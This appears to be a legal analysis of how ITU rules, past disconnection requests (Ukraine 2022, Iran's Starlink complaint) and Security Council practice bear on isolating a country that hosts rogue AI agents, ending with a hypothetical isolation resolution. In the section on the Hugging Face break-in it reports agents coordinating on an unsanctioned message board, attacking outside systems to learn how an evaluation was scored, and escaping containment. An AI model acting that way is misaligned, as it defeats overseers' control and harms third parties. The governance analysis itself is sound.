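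The Dubai regulations do not bind every ITU member either. They entered into force on 1 January 2015, but under Article 54 of the ITU Constitution a revision applies only to members that have consented to it. Members that signed and then remained silent for three years after that date count as having consented, while those that never signed or joined are not bound. A host state could not invoke the Dubai paragraph against the United States, where many of the largest backbone carriers are based, unless the United States had since accepted the treaty.

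The paragraph has some value in argument between governments that accepted the treaty, although the other government might cite the host state's own obligations in reply. Under Article 6 of the Dubai regulations, members "shall individually and collectively endeavour to ensure the security and robustness" of international networks and to avoid technical harm to them. A government that made no effort to stop agents from attacking foreign networks from its territory would have trouble showing that it had met this obligation. Togo, which had argued forcefully for the right of access, reserved the right when it signed not to apply the treaty to states that failed to abide by it. If other governments took the same position, a host state's claim to access would depend partly on its own conduct.

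The paragraph would matter least if the Security Council ordered the isolation, because the duty to carry out that order would prevail under Article 103 of the Charter. To the extent that Resolution 69 concerns unilateral actions, it would not help the host state either, because states carrying out a binding Council decision are not acting unilaterally.

### The Doha conference of November 2026

The ITU's members had a chance to return to these questions at the Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha, which ended on 27 November 2026. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 of the 194 members attended and 158 signed the results. Before the conference, some governments had proposed new negotiations on the telecommunication regulations, while others wanted to stop reviewing them. The ITU did not explain in its closing announcement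 how the conference resolved this disagreement, and only authorised users can access the provisional text.

None of the decisions made public so far changes the rules on stoppage or suspension. The conference did agree to cooperate more closely on making submarine cables and other networks more resilient, through research, technical assistance and shared operating practices. Better repair and more alternative routes would help countries that lose a cable by accident. The added routes would also give a host state's traffic more ways around any government that had suspended service with it.

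## Two requests to cut connections: Ukraine in 2022 and Iran since 2023

Article 35 of the ITU Constitution helps only a government whose own carriers handle the traffic. A government that wants to cut a link run from abroad has to persuade someone else to do it. In 2022 Ukraine asked the organisations that manage internet names and addresses to act against Russia, and they refused. Since 2023 Iran has been trying to get the satellite internet service Starlink switched off in its territory. The ITU's Radio Regulations Board agreed that Starlink had no permission to operate there but could not stop the service.

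### What Ukraine asked for

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Four days later Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's deputy prime minister for digital affairs, wrote to the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit corporation in California that coordinates the internet's system of names. Fedorov (2022) asked for three measures:

- ICANN should revoke the top-level domains .ru, .рф and .su, permanently or for a time. A top-level domain is the last part of a website's name. Without an entry for .ru in the internet's central directory, computers anywhere would soon be unable to find sites by their .ru names.
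- It should help to revoke the security certificates of sites in those domains. Browsers use certificates to check that a site is genuine and to encrypt the connection.
- It should shut down root servers in Moscow and St Petersburg. Root servers hold the top level of the directory and direct computers to the right place for each top-level domain.

Fedorov also announced a request to RIPE NCC, the Amsterdam-based registry that records which networks in Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia hold which IP addresses. He asked it to withdraw the right of all its Russian members to use their addresses.

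He justified the requests by pointing to Russia's attacks on civilian buildings and its breach of the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. The measures were meant to stop propaganda and steer users towards reliable information in other domains. He cited no rule allowing ICANN to punish a state.

### Why ICANN and RIPE NCC refused

ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, refused on 2 March. In a letter reproduced in full in OnlineDomain's *Ukraine asks ICANN for sanctions targeting Russia ICANN refuses* (2022), he wrote that ICANN has "no sanction-levying authority". For a country's domain, ICANN mainly checks requests from authorised parties inside that country. The agreed global policies do not let it disconnect a domain on its own initiative or at another country's request. David Olive, an ICANN vice president, told community leaders the same in a message relayed in Peregrine's *Reply to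 the Deputy Prime Minister, Minister of Digital Transformation of Ukraine* (2022), and described the daily running of these domains as "a local responsibility".

Marby could point out that other organisations issue certificates. His answer that independent operators maintain the root servers was less complete, because the address in Fedorov's letter belongs to one that ICANN runs itself, with copies in many countries. ICANN could presumably have switched off the copies in Russia, but computers there would have queried others.

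RIPE NCC refused on 10 March. In RIPE NCC's *Official Request from Ukrainian Government to Help Stop Russian War* (2022), its managing director, Hans Petter Holen, condemned the violence but wrote that the registry had no mandate to withdraw the addresses. Dutch law and policies developed by its community govern the registry, and it could not act unilaterally. He added that registrations should not serve "as a means to enforce political outcomes".

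Holen also doubted that the measure would work. Network operators consult the registry but decide for themselves where to send traffic, so deleting Russian entries would probably have had little immediate effect on Russia's connections. Deleting them would also have made it harder for operators to see where traffic came from and decide what to block.

Others objected to disconnecting Russia at all. Andrew Sullivan, head of the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, called it a "slippery slope" towards a divided network, according to Tech Newsday's *ICANN Reject Ukraine's Plea To Revoke Russia's Top Level Domains* (2022).

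Both organisations refused because their own rules gave them no power to impose sanctions, and Ukraine's government had no authority over a corporation in California or an association in Amsterdam. Neither argued that international law protected Russia from disconnection. An order from a government with jurisdiction over it would have changed RIPE NCC's position in particular, since Dutch law binds it. It already freezes the registrations of members under EU sanctions, which stops them from transferring addresses but leaves their networks running.

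ICANN is subject to American law, but American judges have been wary of applying it to a country's domain. In 2016 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to let victims of terrorism seize Iran's domain, .ir, to collect damages. The court assumed without deciding that creditors could seize the domain as property, but refused because of the harm to everyone who used it and to ICANN's role. Judges would treat a clear order from Congress or the President differently, though ICANN would no doubt contest it.

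Even with such orders, withdrawing names and addresses would be a poor way to stop rogue agents. Agents can reach a machine by its IP address, or use a name in a domain such as .com. People in the host state would lose the websites of their own banks and hospitals. Holen's point about identifying traffic matters even more for isolation, because a carrier told to drop the host state's traffic needs to know which addresses belong there. The registry is one of the main places to look, so the isolating states would do better to leave its records intact.

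### What the carriers did on their own

Some private companies did cut connections to Russia. Cogent, a large American backbone carrier, told its Russian customers that it would end their service on 4 March 2022, citing economic sanctions and the uncertain security situation. Its chief executive, Dave Schaeffer, said he wanted to prevent the Russian government from using the company's fast links for cyberattacks, not to keep ordinary Russians offline. Lumen, another American backbone carrier, withdrew a few days later. The London Internet Exchange, where networks hand traffic to one another, stopped serving two big Russian operators, Rostelecom and MegaFon.

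Schaeffer's reason is close to the case for isolating a host state, because he wanted to contain attacks rather than pressure a government. The withdrawals did little to contain them, though. Russia lost some capacity but stayed online, because other foreign carriers kept serving Russian networks and the large Russian operators had their own links abroad.

These companies did not need Article 35, which is a right of governments. A company that chooses to drop a customer mainly has to consider its contracts and licence terms. Russia might have complained that the American government had breached its Article 38 duty to keep traffic moving, but the claim would have been weak while so many other routes remained open.

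The US government did not want a general cut in Russia's communications, and in April 2022 the Treasury authorised most telecommunications dealings with Russia that US sanctions might otherwise have blocked. The Security Council had made much the same choice for Yugoslavia in 1993.

### Why there was no order from above

A binding Security Council decision would have overridden both refusals. The United States and the Netherlands would have had to order ICANN and RIPE NCC to comply, and every country whose carriers served Russia would have had to give those carriers similar orders. But Russia could have vetoed any such decision. Three days before Fedorov wrote to ICANN, it had vetoed a draft resolution deploring the invasion.

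The ITU had no power to order the disconnection Ukraine had requested. In March 2022 its Council, which governs the organisation between plenipotentiary conferences, instead adopted a resolution on helping Ukraine rebuild its telecommunications.

Russia has since used the ITU's rules against Ukraine. It complained that someone in Ukraine had been deliberately jamming its Yamal 402 satellite since January 2025, disrupting television and commercial networks in Russia. In July 2026, the Radio Regulations Board urged Ukraine to comply with Article 45 of the ITU Constitution, which forbids harmful interference, and asked it to investigate any further jamming (ITU, *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion*, 2026). The Board did not discuss whether a country under attack might have a legal excuse for jamming. States that jammed a host state's satellites could expect similar treatment from the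 Board, and would have to find an excuse elsewhere in international law.

The Russian case suggests that governments trying to isolate a host state connected by cable would have to order carriers to withdraw. When some carriers withdraw voluntarily, the rest can take over their customers, so the governments would need to order every carrier under their authority to withdraw at about the same time.

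### Iran's complaint about Starlink

Starlink, which the American company SpaceX operates, provides internet access through thousands of satellites in low orbit. A customer needs only a small dish, called a terminal. Iran's government has not licensed the service, but people have smuggled terminals into the country and use them to get around censorship and internet shutdowns.

Iran took the matter to the Radio Regulations Board, a group of twelve elected specialists who oversee how governments apply the ITU's Radio Regulations. ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services* collects the Board's conclusions from March 2023 to March 2026. They rest mainly on three texts:

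- Under Article 18 of the Radio Regulations, no private person or company may operate a transmitting station without a licence from the government of the country to which the station is subject.
- Resolution 22 of the World Radiocommunication Conference, the meeting that revises those regulations about every four years, applies this to satellite terminals. They may transmit from a country only if its government has authorised them. The government that registered the satellite system with the ITU, known as the notifying administration, must limit their use accordingly "to the extent practicable".
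- Resolution 25 covers satellite systems that offer personal communications to the public across borders, and also depends on national authorisation.

Resolution 22 also requires a government that finds unauthorised terminals to do what it can to stop them, and it requires the notifying administration to cooperate to the maximum extent possible.

Norway was the notifying administration for the satellite filings that Starlink used, and the United States was listed on them as an "associated" administration, which made it harder to say who was responsible. *International regulators ask US, Norway to 'immediately disable' Starlink service in Iran* (de Selding, October 2023) reported that the two countries shared the notifying role. Two years later, the Board held that an associated administration had no obligations under the Radio Regulations. Iran, meanwhile, had trouble corresponding with two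 governments at once. In March 2026, the Board noted that the United States had itself brought into use frequencies for satellite systems supporting Starlink, and it resumed addressing its demands to both governments.

### Eleven meetings

| Meeting | What the Board did |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | Reminded governments of the licensing rule and asked Iran for details |
| Mid-2023 | Accepted Iran's measurements showing that a terminal in Iran could connect abroad |
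| October 2023 | Found a "direct contravention" of the rules and asked Norway and the United States to disable the terminals at once |
| Early 2024 | Concluded that Starlink seemed to check where terminals were, and repeated the demand |
| Mid-2024 | Called for the same action in Iran that Starlink had taken in other countries |
| Late 2024 | Held that restrictions in customer contracts did not amount to compliance |
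| Early 2025 | Urged Norway to have terminals disabled remotely if necessary |
| Mid-2025 | Read into Resolution 22 an implied duty to use all available and necessary means |
| Late 2025 | Ordered publication of a web page on the case |
| March 2026 | Found Norway in breach, but said it could not suspend Starlink's frequency registrations |
| July 2026 | Repeated these conclusions after Iran again asked for suspension |

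The demands became firmer, but the Board noted in July 2026 that there had been no progress since the case began.

### What Norway and the United States answered

Both governments said they required Starlink to operate only where it had permission. SpaceX did not sell or activate terminals in Iran, and it had permanently disabled the ones that Iran identified. But the governments maintained that an operator could not practicably check the location of every terminal that contacted its satellites. Space Intel Report, a trade publication, reported in July 2024 that the US Federal Communications Commission also considered it impracticable to deny coverage to a particular area.

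The Board had good reasons to doubt this. Users who connected from Iran received a warning in English and Persian, so the system almost certainly knew roughly where they were. Starlink had also cut off users by location in other countries. In 2025 it disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centres in Myanmar. The Board repeatedly asked why Starlink could not do the same in Iran, but neither government gave a specific explanation.

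Their legal argument was better, because Resolution 22 does not mention locating terminals or disabling them remotely, and the Board itself described the duty to do so as implied. Norway said that it would not impose the Board's demands on the operator without an explicit requirement, and that the Board should not be interpreting what the conference had intended. In 2026 the United States went further and argued that the Board was exceeding its mandate under the ITU Constitution. The Board replied that its mandate included matters that its rules of procedure could not resolve.

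The Board's reading is still more convincing. If Iran had to find each terminal before Norway had to act, the duty to cooperate would be nearly useless against a small dish that its owner can hide or move. The Board's demand was also achievable, because it accepted that an operator had to act only once a government had reported unauthorised transmissions, and did not have to track terminals licensed by other countries or remove a territory from its coverage. However, Iran weakened its own case by repeatedly describing its vast territory and difficult terrain without explaining what it had done to find the terminals.

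The licensing rule applied regardless of what Iranians were using Starlink for, and it contains no exception for access to uncensored news. There is a strong argument that a government should not be able to cut its people off from such news, and this probably helps to explain why neither Washington nor Oslo was eager to comply.

### The position in 2026

The dispute escalated during protests in January 2026, when Iran's ambassador in Geneva wrote to the ITU that terrorist groups were using Starlink to coordinate sabotage, according to ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026). He cited the Board's decisions and asked for immediate, practical steps. Iran had also tried jamming Starlink, and the secretary of its Supreme Council of Cyberspace said it had managed to disrupt the service during the January events, according to APA's *Iran says Starlink would be a legitimate target* (2026).

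Jamming by a government on its own territory raises fewer legal problems than the American plans for Rwanda did, because it needs no foreign aircraft. An unlicensed terminal does not operate in accordance with the Radio Regulations, so the ban on harmful interference does not protect it. But a jammer that also disrupted satellite navigation, or licensed users across the border, could breach Article 45.

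At the July meeting, neither Norway nor the United States replied to Iran's latest complaint. The Iranian state media outlet PressTV reported in *Iran summons Norwegian envoy over US weaponization of Starlink for subversion* (2026) that Iran summoned the Norwegian envoy on 4 October and criticised Norway for failing to meet its ITU obligations.

The next opportunity to change the rules is the World Radiocommunication Conference, which opens on 18 October 2027, according to Space Intel Report. Its agenda includes unauthorised satellite terminals, and the Board will report on its difficulties with Resolution 22. The conference could write the implied duty into the text, which would remove Norway's main objection, but without a penalty, compliance would still depend on the governments concerned.

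### What the Board could not do

The Board does have some power over satellite registrations. At the same July meeting it had a Chinese network called BLMIT-1 removed from the ITU's frequency register, because China had not answered requests for proof that a satellite was using the frequencies. The Radio Regulations provide for removal in such cases, but they do not let the Board suspend a registration when the responsible government has ignored Resolution 22.

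Starlink's satellites would have kept transmitting even if their registration had been suspended. Registration gives a satellite system international recognition and protection from interference by later users. Losing it might have worried investors and complicated SpaceX's dealings with other operators. Only SpaceX, or a government able to give it orders, could have turned off the terminals in Iran.

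### Isolating a host state by satellite

The Starlink case suggests that a satellite link is easy to cut when the operator's government wants it cut. The company can remotely disable terminals in a chosen area. The ITU's rules already require disabling terminals that the host state has not licensed, and for licensed terminals, the operator's government can rely on its right under Article 35 to suspend service.

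If the operator's government refuses to act, other states can do very little. The licensing rule supported Iran and the Board was sympathetic, but after more than three years Iran still could not get the terminals turned off. States trying to isolate another state's territory would be in a weaker position, because the procedure in Resolution 22 is designed for complaints by the government of the territory where the terminals are. A host state that tolerated the agents could decline to complain, or make the terminals lawful by licensing them.

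A host state that wanted to remove the agents but could not find their terminals would be in nearly the same position as Iran. It could report the transmissions and ask the notifying administration to have the terminals disabled. This could take anywhere from hours to years, depending on how willing that administration's government was to help.

Satellite links would matter even if the isolating states had cut every cable. With one terminal uploading 20 megabits per second, the agents could send a one-terabyte file, large enough to hold a big AI model, out of the country in about four and a half days. Using several terminals would take less time, and coordinating attacks would require far less data.

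The operator might not notice who was using a particular terminal. Dunya News' *Iran used Starlink in attacks on US forces* (2026) relays a November report that SpaceX staff had linked two unauthorised uses of Starlink to Iran's efforts against American forces. SpaceX denied that Iran had used the service, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Denies Starlink Use by Iran as Dispute Escalates Over Terminals* (2026), so the episode may not have happened as described. But identifying hostile users is harder than disabling every terminal in an area, so an isolation order would work better if it cut off the whole territory and allowed only listed terminals, such as those at hospitals and embassies.

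The host state's government would also need one of those terminals, because it would remain an ITU member with satellite registrations to defend and deadlines to meet. After Iran stopped responding to the ITU, the Radiocommunication Bureau treated it as having objected whenever another country's plans might affect Iranian frequencies, starting with filings from 28 February 2026. By July Iran was sending its own comments again, and the Board told the Bureau to consult Iran about ending the arrangement. The ITU could protect an isolated host state in the same way, without restoring any link that the agents could use.

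## Whether rogue AI agents in a country could count as a threat to the peace

Before the Security Council can order states to isolate a country, it must make a finding under Article 39 of the Charter, most likely that there is a threat to the peace. The Charter does not define that term. The Council's past findings would support such a finding if rogue agents attacked hospitals or power grids abroad and the host government refused to stop them. The case is weaker if the agents have only copied themselves. If the government denies that it has any agents, the main difficulty is proving that it does.

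### How far the Council has stretched the term

Article 39 leaves it to the Security Council to determine whether a threat to the peace exists. De Souza Dias notes that the Council has interpreted the term very broadly, including events inside one country that endanger others only indirectly. The judges in *Tadić* held that the Council's discretion has limits, but these are loose. De Souza Dias finds that, in practice, the situations the Council has treated as threats have had at least an indirect link to armed conflict, violence or material harm to people, objects or the environment.

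| Resolution | What the Council called a threat | Chapter VII invoked |
|---|---|---|
| 748 (1992) | Libya's failure to show by its actions that it had renounced terrorism | Yes |
| 1054 (1996) | Sudan's failure to hand over suspects in an assassination attempt and stop sheltering terrorists | Yes |
| 1267 (1999) | The Taliban's failure to stop sheltering and training terrorists | Yes |
| 1373 (2001) | Any act of international terrorism | Yes |
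| 1540 (2004) | The spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons | Yes |
| 2177 (2014) | The extent of the Ebola outbreak in Africa | No |

The Council adopted resolution 1373 seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It dealt with terrorism in general rather than one country or incident, and ordered every state to deny terrorists safe haven and keep them from using its territory against other states. Attacks by rogue AI agents probably don't count as terrorism, which is usually understood to involve people who mean to spread fear or coerce a government. If they did, the Council would hardly need a new finding that they threaten the peace.

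In resolution 1540, the Council acted against a danger that was still mostly in the future by requiring states to pass and enforce laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state groups.

Ebola is the nearest parallel to software that spreads by itself, since a virus has no intentions and no government had sent it across a border. But in resolution 2177 the Council imposed no sanctions, and even called on states to lift travel and border restrictions that were isolating the affected countries. A host government that was trying to remove the agents and needed help could cite that call to oppose a plan to cut off its communications. In 2020 the Council used weaker language for COVID-19, calling the pandemic "likely to endanger" international peace and security. That phrase comes from Chapter VI of the Charter, on peaceful settlement, and is not enough to invoke Article 41.

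The Council did not go as far on climate change. In December 2021 Ireland and Niger proposed a resolution asking the Secretary-General to make climate-related security risks a central part of the UN's work on preventing conflict. The draft contained no sanctions. Twelve members voted for it, China abstained, India voted against it, and Russia vetoed it. Russia objected to turning a scientific and economic question into a political one, and India wanted to leave the subject to the UN's climate negotiations, in which nearly all states take part.

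A resolution declaring AI in general a threat to the peace would invite the same objections. A resolution would be easier to defend if it named particular agents, the data centres they ran in and a government that had ignored requests to act, because it would then resemble the resolutions on Sudan and the Taliban.

### What evidence the Hugging Face break-in left

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents suggests what facts the Council might have. Hugging Face reconstructed the agents' actions from its own systems, and OpenAI confirmed its part. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning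 how the evaluation was scored.

Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's agents were also involved in an incident in May at RubyGems, a library of shared software, and that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached external systems during tests.

The Security Council would have had trouble calling the Hugging Face break-in a threat to the peace. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, the agents did not attack a hospital or a power station, and their developer wanted them stopped. The agents' odd motive would not have ruled out such a finding, though, because the Council called the Ebola outbreak a threat to peace even though no hostile intent was involved.

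The episode also shows how much the evidence depends on cooperation. If similar agents ran in a host state that would not help, the victims could still supply their logs, but nobody outside that state could examine the machines or read the agents' messages to one another. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, suggested at the Council's September meeting that companies be required to share full records of what their agents do. Such a rule would help much less with copies running on someone else's computers than with agents that a company still controlled.

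OpenAI is based in the United States, a permanent member of the Council. If agents built by an American company escaped to another country, the host state could reply that the danger had started in the United States. That would embarrass the United States but would not be a legal defence, because Article 39 requires the Council to determine whether a threat exists, not who created it. The agents' American origin might help with proof, since the developer would know how they behaved before they escaped and could give the Council its records.

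### Agents attacking systems abroad

If AI agents in a host state were attacking hospitals and electricity networks in other countries, and the host government had received the evidence and done nothing, the closest precedents would be the Council's findings on Libya, Sudan and the Taliban. Each time, the Council described the authorities' failure to comply with its earlier requests as the threat to the peace. It did not have to prove that they had ordered an attack. Here the Council could demand that the host government disconnect specified machines by a set date, and find a threat to the peace if the government refused.

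The kind of damage would matter. De Souza Dias considers attacks on health care and other vital services strong candidates for a finding of a threat to the peace, along with ransomware (software that locks a victim's data until someone pays) and attacks hidden in widely used software. One example is NotPetya, which in 2017 hit Ukraine's main airport and state banks and shut down automatic radiation sensors at Chernobyl, so staff had to take measurements by hand. It is less clear whether harm to data alone would be enough. De Souza Dias expects it may be in future, because the economic losses can be serious enough to damage relations between states. For now, a resolution would be easier to defend if it cited a blackout or a closed hospital rather than stolen files.

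The Council does not seem to have called any cyberattack, on its own, a threat to the peace. It made no such finding in May 2021, when a criminal group based in Russia disrupted a major fuel pipeline in the United States. The lack of such a finding is a weakness in the precedents, but the reason for it may have little to do with the law. De Souza Dias observes that the most serious cyber operations up to then had implicated at least one permanent member.

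The Council would also need evidence that the agents were running in the host state. Attackers can route traffic through virtual private networks or other people's computers, so an attack that seems to come from the host state may only pass through it. Victims' logs alone would seldom be enough to prove where the agents were running. Records from the carriers and from whoever rented out the computers would be better evidence, as would a test in which the attacks stopped when a particular data centre was disconnected.

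The host state's own responsibility is a separate matter. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. Mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships. The Court never established who laid them, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. A government that knew where the agents were and let them keep attacking would be in a similar position, although some states dispute how far such duties apply in cyberspace.

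The Council does not have to resolve that dispute, because a threat to the peace need not involve a breach of international law. The host government's failure to act would still matter a great deal in practice. If the government were doing all it could, the sensible response would be to send technicians, and the Council would find it hard to justify punishing the country instead.

### Agents that copy themselves but have not attacked

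Suppose the agents are spreading through data centres in the host state and acquiring more computing power, but have harmed nobody abroad. Resolution 1540 supports acting before the damage is done, and resolution 2177 supports treating uncontrolled spread as a danger in itself. Together they would allow the Council to find a threat to the peace, but the argument has gaps. The effects of nuclear and chemical weapons were well known when the Council adopted resolution 1540, and Ebola had already killed thousands of people when it adopted resolution 2177. The harm from the agents would be a forecast, and de Souza Dias reads "threat" as implying that the harm is imminent.

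The evidence would therefore have to show what the agents could do. Investigators might test a captured copy to see whether it could break into well-defended systems, and measure how quickly the agents were spreading. Signs that they resisted removal or were preparing to copy themselves abroad would help more than general warnings about AI. Without such evidence, sceptical members could argue that the proposal, like the climate draft, dealt with a long-term risk that belonged in another forum.

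The host state's failure to prevent harm carries little weight at this stage. The *Corfu Channel* duty applies to acts that violate other states' rights, and agents running on computers that someone in the host state lets them use may not have committed any such acts. That would change if the agents copied themselves onto foreign machines without permission, because each copy would involve breaking into a computer in another country.

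A milder option for the Council is to investigate under Article 34 of the Charter, which covers any situation that might lead to international friction or a dispute. De Souza Dias thinks a single cyber incident or a series of them would qualify, but a general problem such as ransomware would not. An investigation could establish what the agents were capable of and whether the government would cooperate. However, agents that could copy themselves in hours might have left the country before the investigators arrived.

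### A government that denies the agents exist

The Security Council could find a threat to the peace even if the host state denied having the agents. Sudan said it had searched for the suspects in the assassination attempt and could not find them, but the Council still called Sudan's failure to comply a threat to the peace. The Council could likewise demand that the host state admit inspectors to named data centres, and treat a refusal as the threat. Members could all observe a refusal, so they would not have to agree first on what was inside the buildings.

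Treating a refusal to admit inspectors as evidence of hidden agents can mislead, because a government may instead be protecting military secrets in the same building. In February 2003 the United States told the Council that Iraq was concealing banned weapons, and after the invasion searchers found no stockpiles. Many governments would remember this if the evidence against a host state came mainly from one country's intelligence services.

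In *Corfu Channel*, the International Court of Justice accepted that a state harmed from another's territory often cannot get direct proof, because the other state controls access to the evidence. The Court therefore allowed more use of inference and circumstantial evidence, provided that they left no room for reasonable doubt. The Security Council is not a court and has no fixed standard of proof, but it could reason in the same way from several kinds of evidence, such as traffic that foreign carriers had traced to one building and messages from AI agents operating there.

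Whether the host state has breached its own duty depends on what it knew. An honest government might have failed to find the agents. Other states could make it harder for the government to claim ignorance by giving it the addresses of the machines running the agents and asking for a reply. If the government checked those machines and shared the results, its denial would be much more credible than if it did nothing.

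The Council is poorly equipped to judge such evidence. *Aware but Unwired*, a September 2026 report from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, finds that the Council lacks structured access to technical expertise on AI and has difficulty attributing responsibility through its existing mechanisms. The UN now has a scientific panel on AI, but the Council has no systematic way to draw on it. In an emergency, the Council would probably hear from rival experts chosen by its members.

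### Why Article 2(7) does not bar enforcement

The host state would probably invoke Article 2(7) of the Charter, which bars the UN from intervening in essentially domestic matters. This objection has two answers.

Rogue AI agents in a country may not be an essentially domestic matter. Agents that attack foreign hospitals affect other states directly, and de Souza Dias points out that disputes over digital technology easily fall outside one state's exclusive jurisdiction because the technology crosses borders. This argument is weaker for agents that have stayed inside the host state.

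Even if the matter is domestic, Article 2(7) of the Charter makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII. Once the Security Council has found a threat to the peace and ordered states to cut communications under Article 41, the host state cannot block the order by claiming domestic jurisdiction. Otherwise a government could shield almost any threat by keeping its source at home. The Council has often acted on events inside a single country, including minority rule in Southern Rhodesia and the genocide in Rwanda.

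At San Francisco, the sponsoring governments proposed a broader exception covering everything the Council did under this part of the Charter, including recommendations. Australia feared that an aggressor could threaten war over another state's internal policy and the Council would then press the victim to give way, so it proposed limiting the exception to enforcement measures, and the conference agreed. A binding order to disconnect the host state clearly qualifies. A recommendation to disconnect it, or an investigation under Article 34, is harder to fit within the exception and might have to be justified by arguing that the matter is international.

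### What the Council has heard about AI

Britain held the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States held the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). France convened the meeting of 23 September 2026, which dealt with the safety of increasingly capable systems.

The invited speakers described loss of control in terms that would support a finding under Article 39. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio told the Council it faced "an unprecedented threat" that no member could contain alone. He said agents had escaped containment that summer and launched coordinated cyberattacks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said badly managed AI could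 be a risk to humanity as a whole.

Their proposals were more modest. Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Altman asked for common safety standards and secure channels for governments and technical experts to exchange warnings. Amodei suggested common tests for loss-of-control risks and a system for reporting incidents important to global security. The reporting systems would give the Council better evidence, but accounts of the meeting do not mention any of the three proposing sanctions on a state that harboured rogue agents.

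Britain and France were the most receptive of the permanent members. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said the companies' warnings were right and promised to make control of AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI to the atom. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that he urged states to write rules together within the UN and strengthen oversight.

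Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or "constrain it with new global governance structure". His position does not rule out a finding about one host state, since the Council already has its Chapter VII powers. But a resolution that called uncontrolled AI a threat in general terms could be used against American developers, so the United States would have reason to insist on narrow wording.

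China took a mixed position. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better emergency response and cross-border cooperation to deal with AI risks, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He also defended each country's right to choose its own AI technology and criticised exclusive blocs. A joint operation to remove rogue agents would fit these remarks better than a plan by a few Western governments to disconnect a country.

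Russia objected most directly to a role for the Council. RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026) quotes Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, as saying that cyberattacks carried out with AI belonged in a specialised UN forum on information security. He argued that Western states were overrepresented on the Council and might impose their approach on everyone else. Russia made a similar argument against the climate draft. Repkin also said that each state decides in practice how to keep AI under human control, and gave timely intervention and deactivating systems as examples. A host state could cite the first part of that statement in its defence, but other governments could answer that it had not used the control Repkin described.

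Some elected members disagreed with Russia about the Council's role. Liberia's ambassador said that any technology affecting war, sovereignty and geopolitical stability was "squarely within the purview of the Council", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

The Council returned to new technology on 24 November, in an open debate on resolving conflicts. Secretary-General António Guterres named three risks that unregulated AI poses to peace and security: its use on the battlefield, the spread of falsehoods, and an uncontrolled race between companies and countries. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) does not report him listing agents escaping their developers' control as a separate risk. He called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Fu made two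 points that a host state would find useful. He warned against "overstretching the concept of national security" and opposed using technological advantage to interfere in other states' affairs, as Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports.

A new informal group of experts on technology, peace and security first met six days earlier, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). The group could help Council members agree on technical facts, but it cannot make a finding for them.

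By early December 2026 no Security Council resolution had called AI, or the loss of control over it, a threat to the peace. In late November a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on governing AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). But the draft does not cover military uses, and the Assembly cannot make an Article 39 finding for the Council. The Center on International Cooperation says the implications of AI for such findings are underdeveloped and recommends that the Council clarify them. It also thinks the permanent members are too divided to create a dedicated body or agenda item for AI, so it suggests starting with regular briefings and adding AI risks to the Council's work on particular countries.

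## What a lawful isolation resolution would have to contain

Even if at least nine members of the Security Council voted for isolation and no permanent member vetoed it, the resolution would need wording that governments could turn into orders to private carriers. The harm it caused would also have to be proportionate to the danger.

### A hypothetical draft

No government has proposed the resolution outlined here. It is written for the strongest case for isolation, in which agents in the host state are attacking hospitals and power grids abroad and the host government has the evidence but refuses to act.

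| Paragraph | Hypothetical content | Legal work it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Finding | The Council determines that the host state's failure to stop the attacks is a threat to the peace, and acts under Article 41 | Opens the enforcement powers and answers the objection about domestic jurisdiction |
| 2. Demand | The host state shall disconnect listed data centres and admit inspectors within 72 hours | Supplies the decision that the cut enforces, and the test for ending it |
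| 3. First cut | All states shall at once make their operators stop exchanging traffic with listed networks | Binds every UN member |
| 4. Wider cut | The cut extends to the whole country if the host state misses the deadline and experts find agents outside the listed networks | Ties the widest measure to evidence that a narrower one has failed |
| 5. Exemptions | Emergency calls, hospitals, aid agencies, embassies, technicians removing the agents, and neighbours' transit traffic stay connected | Limits the harm to people who pose no danger |
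| 6. Other duties | States shall comply despite any treaty, contract or licence, and shall bar claims against carriers for complying | Makes the conflict with other obligations explicit |
| 7. Committee | A committee and a technical panel monitor the cut and keep the lists current | Lets the measure follow the agents |
| 8. End date | The cut lapses after 30 days unless the Council renews it | Makes the Council justify each extension |

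The draft does not authorise force. The first communications cut starts before the deadline expires because a 72-hour warning would give the agents time to copy themselves abroad. Paragraph 3 must also omit the general telecommunications exemption that the Council gave Yugoslavia in 1993.

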